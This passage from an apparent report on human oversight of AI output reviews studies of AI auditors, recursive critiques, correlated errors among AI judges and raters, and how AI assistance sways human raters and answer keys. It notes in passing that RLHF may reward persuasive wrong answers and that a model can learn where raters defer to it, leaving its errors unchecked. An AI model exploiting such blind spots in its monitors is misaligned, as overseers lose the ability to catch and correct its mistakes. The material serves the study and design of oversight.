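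AI auditors also find errors in published work. *To Err Is Human* (2025) describes an AI checker that flagged 316 possible mistakes in 60 randomly chosen AI papers. People examined each one and confirmed 263 (83%), of which they considered 86 substantive. To estimate how much the checker missed, the researchers planted 90 mistakes. It found 60% of them, including two-thirds of those in formulas but only a little over half of those in the text.

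Judging a research design is harder than finding a wrong formula. In *Tampered ML* (2026), leading models compared pairs of machine-learning research proposals that differed by one planted flaw. They often missed the flaw, and their choices depended partly on which proposal came first. They also favored proposals that were conventional, specific and open about their procedures, even when the flaw was in those features. Real proposals rarely come with a sound version to compare against, so these results probably overstate how well the models would do in practice.

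### Scale AI's automated checker

Scale AI, which sells expert-written training data, has an automated checker for the PhD-level problems described earlier. Two language models solve each problem separately. If their answers differ from each other or from the expert's, they debate, and a third model decides whether the expert was right. By the company's figures, this caught 82% of the wrong answers in its most advanced dataset, compared with 23% for a single model. But the debate also wrongly flagged a larger share of correct answers, by an average of 29 percentage points across the company's tests.

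That many false flags would create a lot of extra work on ordinary tasks, where most answers are right. Suppose 90 of 1,000 answers are wrong, in line with the 9% that final reviewers flagged before the company had the checker. Suppose also that the checker catches 82% of the wrong answers but flags 29% of the correct ones. It would then flag 74 wrong answers and 264 correct ones, so nearly four in five flags would be false and experts would have to recheck a third of the items. The 29% is a cautious assumption, because it is calculated as if the single model had never raised a false flag.

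When Scale AI put the checker before the final review, the share of items that reviewers flagged fell to 1%. The checker evidently removes most of the errors that those reviewers would have caught, but the figure doesn't include errors that both the checker and the reviewers miss. The company's own test set also omits errors the final reviewers missed, because it relies on their verdicts. For the public benchmarks, AI models wrote the wrong answers, and one of the answer keys came from Humanity's Last Exam, where audits have found many errors, so some of the "false" flags there may have been right.

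Scale AI also used the system to advise experts while they worked. Only 15% engaged with its suggestions, but 87% of those changed a wrong answer to the right one.

### Critiques of critiques

If a critique is too hard to judge, someone could critique the critique. In *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025) propose repeating this step, hoping that each critique will be easier to judge than the one before.

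An experiment tested the idea on 32 graduates, most of them full-time data raters, with five sets of 64 multiple-choice questions. At the first level, people answered the questions directly. At the second, they compared two of those answers, wrote a critique and gave their own answer. At the third, they saw two answers and two critiques before answering. In school mathematics, accuracy rose from 66% at the first level to 83% at the second and 91% at the third.

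The third person draws on four earlier pieces of work, so some of this gain could come from the extra effort. Wen, Lou and colleagues therefore also took majority votes that used about the same total effort. The last column of the table gives the better of two votes, one among people who answered directly and one among people who wrote critiques.

| Questions | Direct answer | Critique of critiques | Best vote with equal effort |
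|---|---|---|---|
| English reading | 49% | 61% | 61% |
| School mathematics | 66% | 91% | 87% |
| Chinese reading | 72% | 84% | 84% |
| Figure puzzles | 65% | 80% | 78% |
| Civil service exam | 70% | 86% | 85% |

Each question accounts for 1.6 percentage points, so critiques of critiques beat voting by fewer than three questions in mathematics and by at most one in the other subjects.

In another experiment, people judged answers and critiques from AI models that were better at the questions than they were. People were more accurate than the AI output they judged in 10 of 12 comparisons, but adding another level of critique lowered their accuracy in three of four cases. The researchers had also removed every question that the model always got wrong, where a critique from the same model would be least likely to help.

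When two small AI models did all the criticising themselves, they rarely found the right answer if both of the answers they were comparing were wrong. One model succeeded 14% of the time and the other 1%. At higher levels of critique, both succeeded less than 5% of the time. Newer models may do better, but these mostly chose between the answers they started with.

### When the auditor and the raters miss the same flaws

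Suppose a batch of work contains 100 flaws, of which raters miss 40 and the auditor misses 20. If their errors are independent, both miss 8. If every flaw that the auditor misses is one that the raters also miss, both miss 20. In general, if *r* and *a* are the two miss rates and φ is the correlation between their errors,

share that both miss = ra + φ · √(r(1 − r) · a(1 − a)).

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) measured how often human raters and an AI model were wrong on the same items. The 3,957 items included questions about whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. Groups of three raters were right on 62.5% of the items and the AI on 65.3%. Both were wrong on 22%, compared with the 13% expected if their errors were independent. On the items that people got wrong, the AI was right only 41% of the time. The researchers had chosen tasks that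 models found hard, so these rates don't apply to ordinary work, but they show that an auditor's overall accuracy can overstate how often it catches human errors.

The correlation between people's errors and the AI's was 0.41. With that correlation, the raters and the auditor would both miss 16 of the 100 flaws in the example. The auditor catches 80% of all flaws, but it would catch only 24 of the 40 that raters miss, or 60%.

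Adding a second AI auditor helps less than its accuracy suggests, because AI models resemble each other more than they resemble people. Shi and colleagues found a correlation of 0.60 between two companies' models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between three companies' models in forecasting, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 among people. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models shared more errors, even when from different companies, so better auditors may be less independent of each other.

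Voting can't remove errors that most of the voters share. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority answer of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model scored 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right, but someone without the answer key wouldn't have known which model to believe.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculates how many independent judges a panel is worth. For *k* judges with an average error correlation of φ, the number is

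k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

Kohli's nine AI judges had an average correlation of 0.39, so together they provided about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. The answer key was the majority view of 100 people, and Kohli chose many items that divided them, so some of the "errors" may have been reasonable readings. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) finds a similar problem in a different test, where ten judges provided as much information as 3.5 independent ones. Changing the model family, prompt style or training run didn't remove the shared errors.

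An overseer can reduce the overlap in errors by choosing models that differ more. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) measured the similarity of 38 models' writing by how well a compression program could shorten two texts together. The least similar pairs of models shared about half as many errors beyond chance as the most similar pairs. Prompting a model to think differently is less dependable. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) reports that telling models to be contrarian or to correct for human mistakes did not reliably make their forecasting errors differ from people's.

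### Who checks the auditor?

An overseer needs known answers to measure how much the raters' and auditor's errors overlap, and nobody has them for tasks that are too hard for everyone. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) proposes that hospitals measure the overlap between doctors' errors and an AI system's, but acknowledges that they can do so only for cases they can settle against a reference standard.

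One method seems to avoid this problem, but it gives the right number of flaws only if the rater's and auditor's errors are independent. Ecologists estimate how many fish are in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and counting how many of the next catch have marks. Similarly, if a rater finds 60 flaws and an auditor finds 80, the overseer can estimate the total by multiplying the two numbers and dividing by the number of flaws that both found. Here is what the overseer would conclude in the example with 100 flaws.

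| | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.41 | Full overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws that both find | 48 | 56 | 60 |
| Flaws that at least one finds | 92 | 84 | 80 |
| Estimated total | 100 | 86 | 80 |
| Flaws that seem to remain | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Flaws that do remain | 8 | 16 | 20 |

The more the auditor catches the same flaws as the raters, the more flaws go uncaught. But an overseer who assumes that the two catch flaws independently would estimate that fewer remain, and so would be most satisfied with the auditor that adds least to the raters' work.

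Planted errors provide an answer key, but an auditor can become good at finding planted errors specifically. McAleese and colleagues found that one version of CriticGPT had learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs. Natural errors avoid this problem, but Trębacz and colleagues acknowledge that their test of the newer reviewer contains only problems that people had already identified. If the reviewer raises a new problem, the test can't show whether it is right.

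Even the rate of false alarms depends on human judgment. The raters in the CriticGPT study agreed fairly well on whether a critique mentioned the planted bug, but much less on whether it had invented a problem.

### Flaws that anyone can confirm

The best reply to this circularity is that, as with faulty answer keys, the overseer doesn't have to trust an auditor that can demonstrate the flaw. If an auditor suggests an input that crashes a program, the crash shows a real flaw even if the auditor has a poor record. The overseer could therefore ask the auditor to support every objection with a failing test, a quoted source or a specific false step, and treat objections without such evidence as suggestions.

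The person checking must still make sure the evidence is relevant. An auditor could write a test that, like the faulty ones in SWE-bench, requires details the task never mentioned. To spot this, the person has to understand the task, but usually not the whole program.

Demonstrations don't help when the auditor finds nothing. The work may be sound, the auditor may have missed a flaw, or it may have detected one that it couldn't describe. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) reports that models were better at telling that their own answers were flawed than at explaining why, and that the gap didn't seem to shrink in larger models. McAleese and colleagues later found many opposite cases, in which a critic named a bug that a model trained only to detect altered code had missed. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams may treat a clean review as a guarantee of safety.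 The value of a clean review depends on the auditor's miss rate, which nobody can measure on the hardest work.

Some flaws also have no short demonstration. For example, an auditor can't easily show that an experiment fails to support its conclusion, because experts may disagree about how much support is enough. The auditor's objection is then one more opinion, and the person checking it needs the same judgment that the original rater may have lacked.

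## Do raters remain an independent check when AI helps them judge?

An AI auditor reviews the rater's work after the rater has finished, so the overseer still has a judgment the rater reached alone. An AI assistant helps during the judging, for example by finding sources, explaining a proof or giving its own verdict. The rater's judgment then partly reflects the assistant's, and a test score no longer shows how much the rater contributed.

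Suppose an assistant is right on 90% of yes/no items. A rater who accepts every verdict without reading anything also scores 90%. A second rater reads everything and is right on 88% of the items the assistant gets right and 60% of those it gets wrong. This rater scores 85%, so an overseer who compares their scores will prefer the first.

But the first rater never disagrees with the assistant, and so adds nothing to the verdicts the overseer already has. Over 1,000 items, the second rater disagrees with the assistant 168 times and is right in 60 of those cases. If a specialist settles the 168 disagreements correctly, accuracy rises from 90% to 96%.

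### Google DeepMind's fact-checking study

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, looked for ways to combine people and AI that beat either alone. Their raters judged whether a sentence from a reply by Google's Gemini was factually accurate. Three specially trained fact-checkers had judged each of 1,918 sentences, and their majority verdict was the answer key. The researchers recruited the raters through Prolific, a platform for finding research participants, without selecting them for fact-checking skill.

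The AI fact-checker splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, selects quotations, explains whether they support each claim and gives a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and took the most common verdict. Its confidence was the share of usable runs that gave this verdict. This measures how often the system would repeat its answer, as a person's confidence does in Koriat's account, but here it also tracked accuracy fairly well.

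The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences and individual raters on 75.1%. Taking the majority of several raters raised the human figure to 80.6%, or 84.7% according to the paper's appendix. On the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, the raters' majority was right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Sending those sentences to people and keeping the AI's verdict on the rest raised accuracy to 89.3%, significantly better than the AI alone. The researchers picked the 62% cut-off using the same sentences, so the gain could be smaller on new ones.

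This routing protects against errors only where the AI's confidence is low. By the study's figures, the AI made about 236 errors, and about 125 of them were in sentences that no person would see because its confidence was above the cut-off.

### What raters did with the AI's help

Jain and colleagues then tested whether assistance made people better at judging the 280 hard sentences. They compared ten groups, averaging 72 people each. One group worked without AI help, eight saw different parts of the AI's output, and one saw two complete fact-checks that argued for opposite verdicts. The table shows individual raters' accuracy in three of the groups and, for comparison, the accuracy of a rater who always defers to the AI.

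| What raters saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | All hard sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |
| (Always deferring) | 100% | 0% | 60.5% |

The 45% is estimated from the other two figures in its row. Only search results with quotations improved overall accuracy significantly. Adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts helped raters more when the AI was right, but made them much less accurate when it was wrong. An overseer who saw only the last column might think this form of help was harmless.

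When the AI is right and the rater is still wrong, the researchers call it under-reliance. Over-reliance means accepting the AI's judgment when it is wrong. They measure it by how much worse raters do with the AI's help than without it on sentences the AI gets wrong. The comparison with unassisted raters matters because people find these sentences harder even without the AI. Over-reliance appeared when raters saw the AI's verdict with either its reasoning or its confidence. Offering a bonus worth an hour's pay for at least 80% accuracy didn't reduce it.

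Showing raters opposing fact-checks caused no measurable over-reliance, but it also didn't help when the AI was right. They may have ignored the fact-checks, which contained twice as much text as any other form of help. Search results without selected quotations also made little difference.

When the AI supplies quotations, the rater still decides the verdict, but the AI chooses which quotations to show. A rater who reads three accurate quotations can be misled if the AI left out a fourth that contradicts them.

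In a further round, people from all the earlier groups judged the hard sentences with search results and quotations. Their majority was right on 84.5%, which raised the combined system's accuracy to 91.3%. This is the study's best result, but the assisted raters had practised and most of the unassisted raters they were compared with had not. Later, unassisted raters improved from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set, and routing the hard sentences to them gave 90.3%. Adding search results and quotations gave 90.5%, which was not a significant improvement. The full output with confidence now lowered individual accuracy on the hard sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%.

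The evidence for routing is therefore stronger than the evidence for assistance. Jain and colleagues accept that practice may have contributed to the 91.3% and conclude that assistance has to change as raters improve.

### Answering what one knows and deferring on the rest

Assisted raters can beat both unassisted people and the AI without examining the AI's reasoning. In the sandwiching experiment by Bowman and colleagues, non-experts and a chatbot together did better on exam questions than either did alone. Bowman and colleagues thought that cross-examining the chatbot had helped, but Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, suggest that the non-experts did better without examining its reasoning.

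In the transcripts, however, participants sent the chatbot an average of 4.5 messages on exam questions they answered correctly and 5.6 on those they got wrong. They did best when they sent none. Recchia and colleagues propose that people answered the questions they knew and deferred to the chatbot on the others. This doesn't prove their explanation, because people probably also ask more about harder questions. The pattern did not appear in the questions about long stories, where participants had no time to read the whole text and so couldn't have relied on this strategy.

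Some invented numbers show how well the strategy can work. Suppose a rater knows the answers to 400 of 1,000 four-option questions and guesses the rest, scoring 55% alone. A model is right on 65% of both the questions the rater knows and those the rater doesn't. Together they get all 400 known questions and 390 of the others right, or 79%. In general, the rater improves on the model's accuracy by

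share of questions that the rater knows and the model gets wrong.

Now suppose a later model is right on 99% of the questions the rater knows and 80% of the others.

| | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Model's errors on questions the rater knows | 140 | 4 |
| Model's errors on other questions | 210 | 120 |
| Accuracy of rater and model together | 79% | 88% |
| Share of the model's errors that the rater corrects | 40% | 3% |

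The rater's assisted score rises by nine points even though the rater now corrects almost nothing. The strategy stops providing oversight because the model learns what the rater knows, and its remaining errors are on questions where the rater defers to it. RLHF may encourage persuasive wrong answers, which could also lead raters to abandon answers they had right.

### Two experiments on questions people didn't know

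Recchia and colleagues tested how assistance affects raters who have little knowledge of their own to add. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), an extended version of the paper, describes their preliminary experiment in full. Each of 192 people answered one two-choice question on each of four subjects: contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban. They first answered alone and were right 55% of the time. They then questioned GPT-3.5, whose direct answers were right for exactly three of each person's four questions.

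Afterwards, participants were right 71% of the time. They would have scored 75% by copying the model's direct answers. In the 192 cases where the direct answer was wrong, they were right in only 72 (38%), which is worse than guessing. By the same figures, they were right about 82% of the time when the direct answer was right.

Some of those 72 successes weren't the participants' own, because in 20 cases the model gave the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, participants caught the model contradicting itself or pieced the answer together from what it told them. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions won't expose a model that is consistently wrong or good at deceiving.

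Half the participants first read arguments that a language model had written for both answers. Those who did scored 73% and the rest scored 69%, but the overall benefit was not significant. The readers did better than the rest on questions the model got wrong, though the researchers had not planned that comparison.

The main experiment gave people more time and better sources. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 two-choice questions on similar subjects. For each, they stated their initial confidence, read an answer by GPT-4, and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. The researchers told them that the AI was right most of the time but not always, and it was right on 75% of the questions. Half the participants also received a list of questions that GPT-4 suggested they research.

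Participants with the suggestions got 73% right and those without got 74%. After their research, both groups were more confident in the AI's answer, even when it was wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so they could partly tell the two apart. A second wave of participants showed the same rise, even though they earned an extra $15 for each right answer.

Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favor information that supports what one already believes. One participant who accepted a wrong answer said there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". Such a person can find many points to confirm in a long answer. In one question, two Lojban translations of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry" differed by a single word, but the AI also explained the words they shared. Someone who checks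 those explanations will find support for the AI's answer without learning which translation is right.

The suggested research questions didn't solve this. Experts who looked at the cases where GPT-4 was wrong thought only 39% of the questions it suggested were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer.

Ten other people did the same research without AI help. They also averaged 73%, but their scores varied much more, with a standard deviation of 12 percentage points compared with 4 to 6 for people who had AI help. Two got about 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 assisted participants, and two others got 50% and 58%. The unassisted group was small, and the researchers hadn't assigned people to it at random. Still, the result suggests that assistance pulls scores towards the AI's accuracy, which makes it harder for an overseer to tell good raters from poor ones.

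These experiments used models from 2023 and people without expertise in the subjects. Recchia and colleagues say the bias may be weaker when experts judge or when raters get better forms of help, such as a debate over several turns.

### Scoring raters on the assistant's errors

An overseer can measure a rater's own contribution by splitting the gold questions into those the assistant gets right and those it gets wrong. If *a* is the assistant's accuracy, *r* is the rater's accuracy when the assistant is right, and *w* is the rater's accuracy when it is wrong, then

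assisted score = a · r + (1 − a) · w.

A rater who always defers to the assistant scores 100% on the items it gets right (*r*) and 0% on the items it gets wrong (*w*), so the rater's overall score equals the assistant's accuracy (*a*). If the assistant is right on 90% of items, this rater scores 90% overall but catches none of the assistant's errors, which are where a human check matters. The overseer needs both *r* and *w*, because a rater who contradicts every verdict has a perfect *w* and an *r* of zero. It is also useful to have raters judge some items without assistance, to show whether a low *w* comes from over-reliance or from items they would have got wrong anyway.

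An ordinary gold test contains too few of the assistant's errors to measure *w*. If the assistant is right 90% of the time, 20 gold questions include two of its errors on average, and about 12% of such tests include none. To see 20 errors, the overseer needs about 200 gold questions, or 2,000 if the assistant is right 99% of the time. It takes less work to collect the assistant's past errors or to show raters deliberately wrong verdicts on questions whose answers the overseer knows.

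*EduPanel* planted errors in the AI scores shown to teachers who rated videos of lessons, moving some scores by at least two points on a five-point scale. The teachers then marked how far they agreed with each score. They rejected 44% of the 26 planted errors and 10% of the scores that were close to the answer key. This gives a *d′* (the skill measure described earlier) of about 1.1. They noticed 55% of four-point errors but only 29% of two-point errors.

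The teachers changed their own scores in only 21% of cases with a planted error. They had already scored the lessons without seeing the AI's scores, so they were often right to leave a sound score alone. An overseer should check both raters' final judgments and whether they object to the AI's.

To calculate *r* and *w*, the overseer needs an answer key that shows which of the assistant's verdicts are right. Without one, the overseer sees only how often the rater agrees with the assistant. Suppose the assistant is right on 900 of 1,000 yes/no items. A perfect rater rejects the 100 wrong verdicts and agrees with the other 900. A poor rater accepts all the wrong verdicts and rejects 100 right ones. Both agree with the assistant 90% of the time, but the poor rater is right on only 80% of the items.

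The overseer can measure an assistant's influence without an answer key by showing its verdict as "correct" to half the raters and "incorrect" to the other half, at random. Then

influence = approval rate when the AI approves − approval rate when the AI rejects.

This measure is 1 for a group that always defers to the AI and 0 for a group that ignores it. But it doesn't show whether the influence is harmful, since it is sensible for raters to trust an assistant that is usually right about things they can't judge. The overseer would also have to discard any ratings that the false verdicts had spoiled.

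As models improve, testing whether AI assistance improves ratings becomes more necessary and more difficult. Jain and colleagues expect the expert answers needed for these tests to become harder to collect, and note that there may already be no good way to get them for some questions, such as those about moral reasoning.

### When agreement with the AI becomes the standard

The case for assisted raters is strongest when the AI identifies something that people then recognise as true. In one of the *EduPanel* videos, the narrator says that cells copy their DNA during the first stage of meiosis, the division that produces eggs and sperm. They actually copy it before meiosis begins. None of the twelve teachers objected when they watched the video alone, but the AI flagged the mistake. Forbidding assistance would have kept the teachers' judgments independent, but they would have missed the error.

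Assistance also makes raters agree with each other more, whether or not they become more accurate. The teachers' chance-corrected agreement rose from 0.38 to 0.50 after they saw the AI's scores and explanations. The researchers take this as evidence that the AI helped the teachers judge more consistently. That may be true, but copying the AI's scores would also raise agreement, and if every teacher did it, they would agree perfectly.

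The AI can influence the answer key too. A researcher settled the final *EduPanel* scores after reading both the teachers' ratings and the AI's comments. The AI's average error was 0.55 points against this key and 0.85 against the consensus the teachers reached before seeing its output. Some of the difference is probably legitimate, since the AI was right about the DNA. But the choice of key also affects how useful the assistance looks. With AI help, the teachers' average error fell by 0.14 points against the researcher's key, but by only 0.05 to 0.10 against keys based on their unassisted ratings. Practice may explain some of the improvement, because no group rated the videos twice without AI.

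*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) tested the effect on a larger scale, with 410 crowdworkers labelling material for subjective tasks. Suggestions from a language model didn't make them faster, but they felt more confident and their labels moved towards the model's. The researchers then used these labels as the answer key for testing a model. Its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of relevant items it finds with the share of its finds that are right, rose by up to 0.56 on some labels. A model could therefore go from failing to passing because its own suggestions had changed the key.

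*Modernizing Ground Truth* (2026) warns of similar "circular validation" when one AI checks another. *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2026) argues that errors compound when people merely correct an AI's proposals and developers then use the results to train or calibrate an AI judge. It suggests having experts decide what information a good answer must contain and using the AI only to check whether an output contains it. This keeps humans in control of the standard, but only if the experts know what a right answer needs.

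Whether to use assistance therefore depends on what the overseer wants from the ratings. Assisted ratings may be the best available labels, especially on items where the AI is unsure and raters see its evidence instead of its conclusions. But they are poor evidence of whether the AI is right, because it helped produce them. An overseer who wants both can have raters record a judgment before they see any AI output, as the teachers did. This preserves a judgment that the AI hasn't influenced, even if the AI sways the raters afterwards.

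Unassisted judgments may be nearly useless on the hardest items. People in Recchia and colleagues' preliminary experiment were right 55% of the time before they consulted the model. Even if their errors were independent, an overseer would need more than 160 such people per question for the majority to be right 90% of the time.
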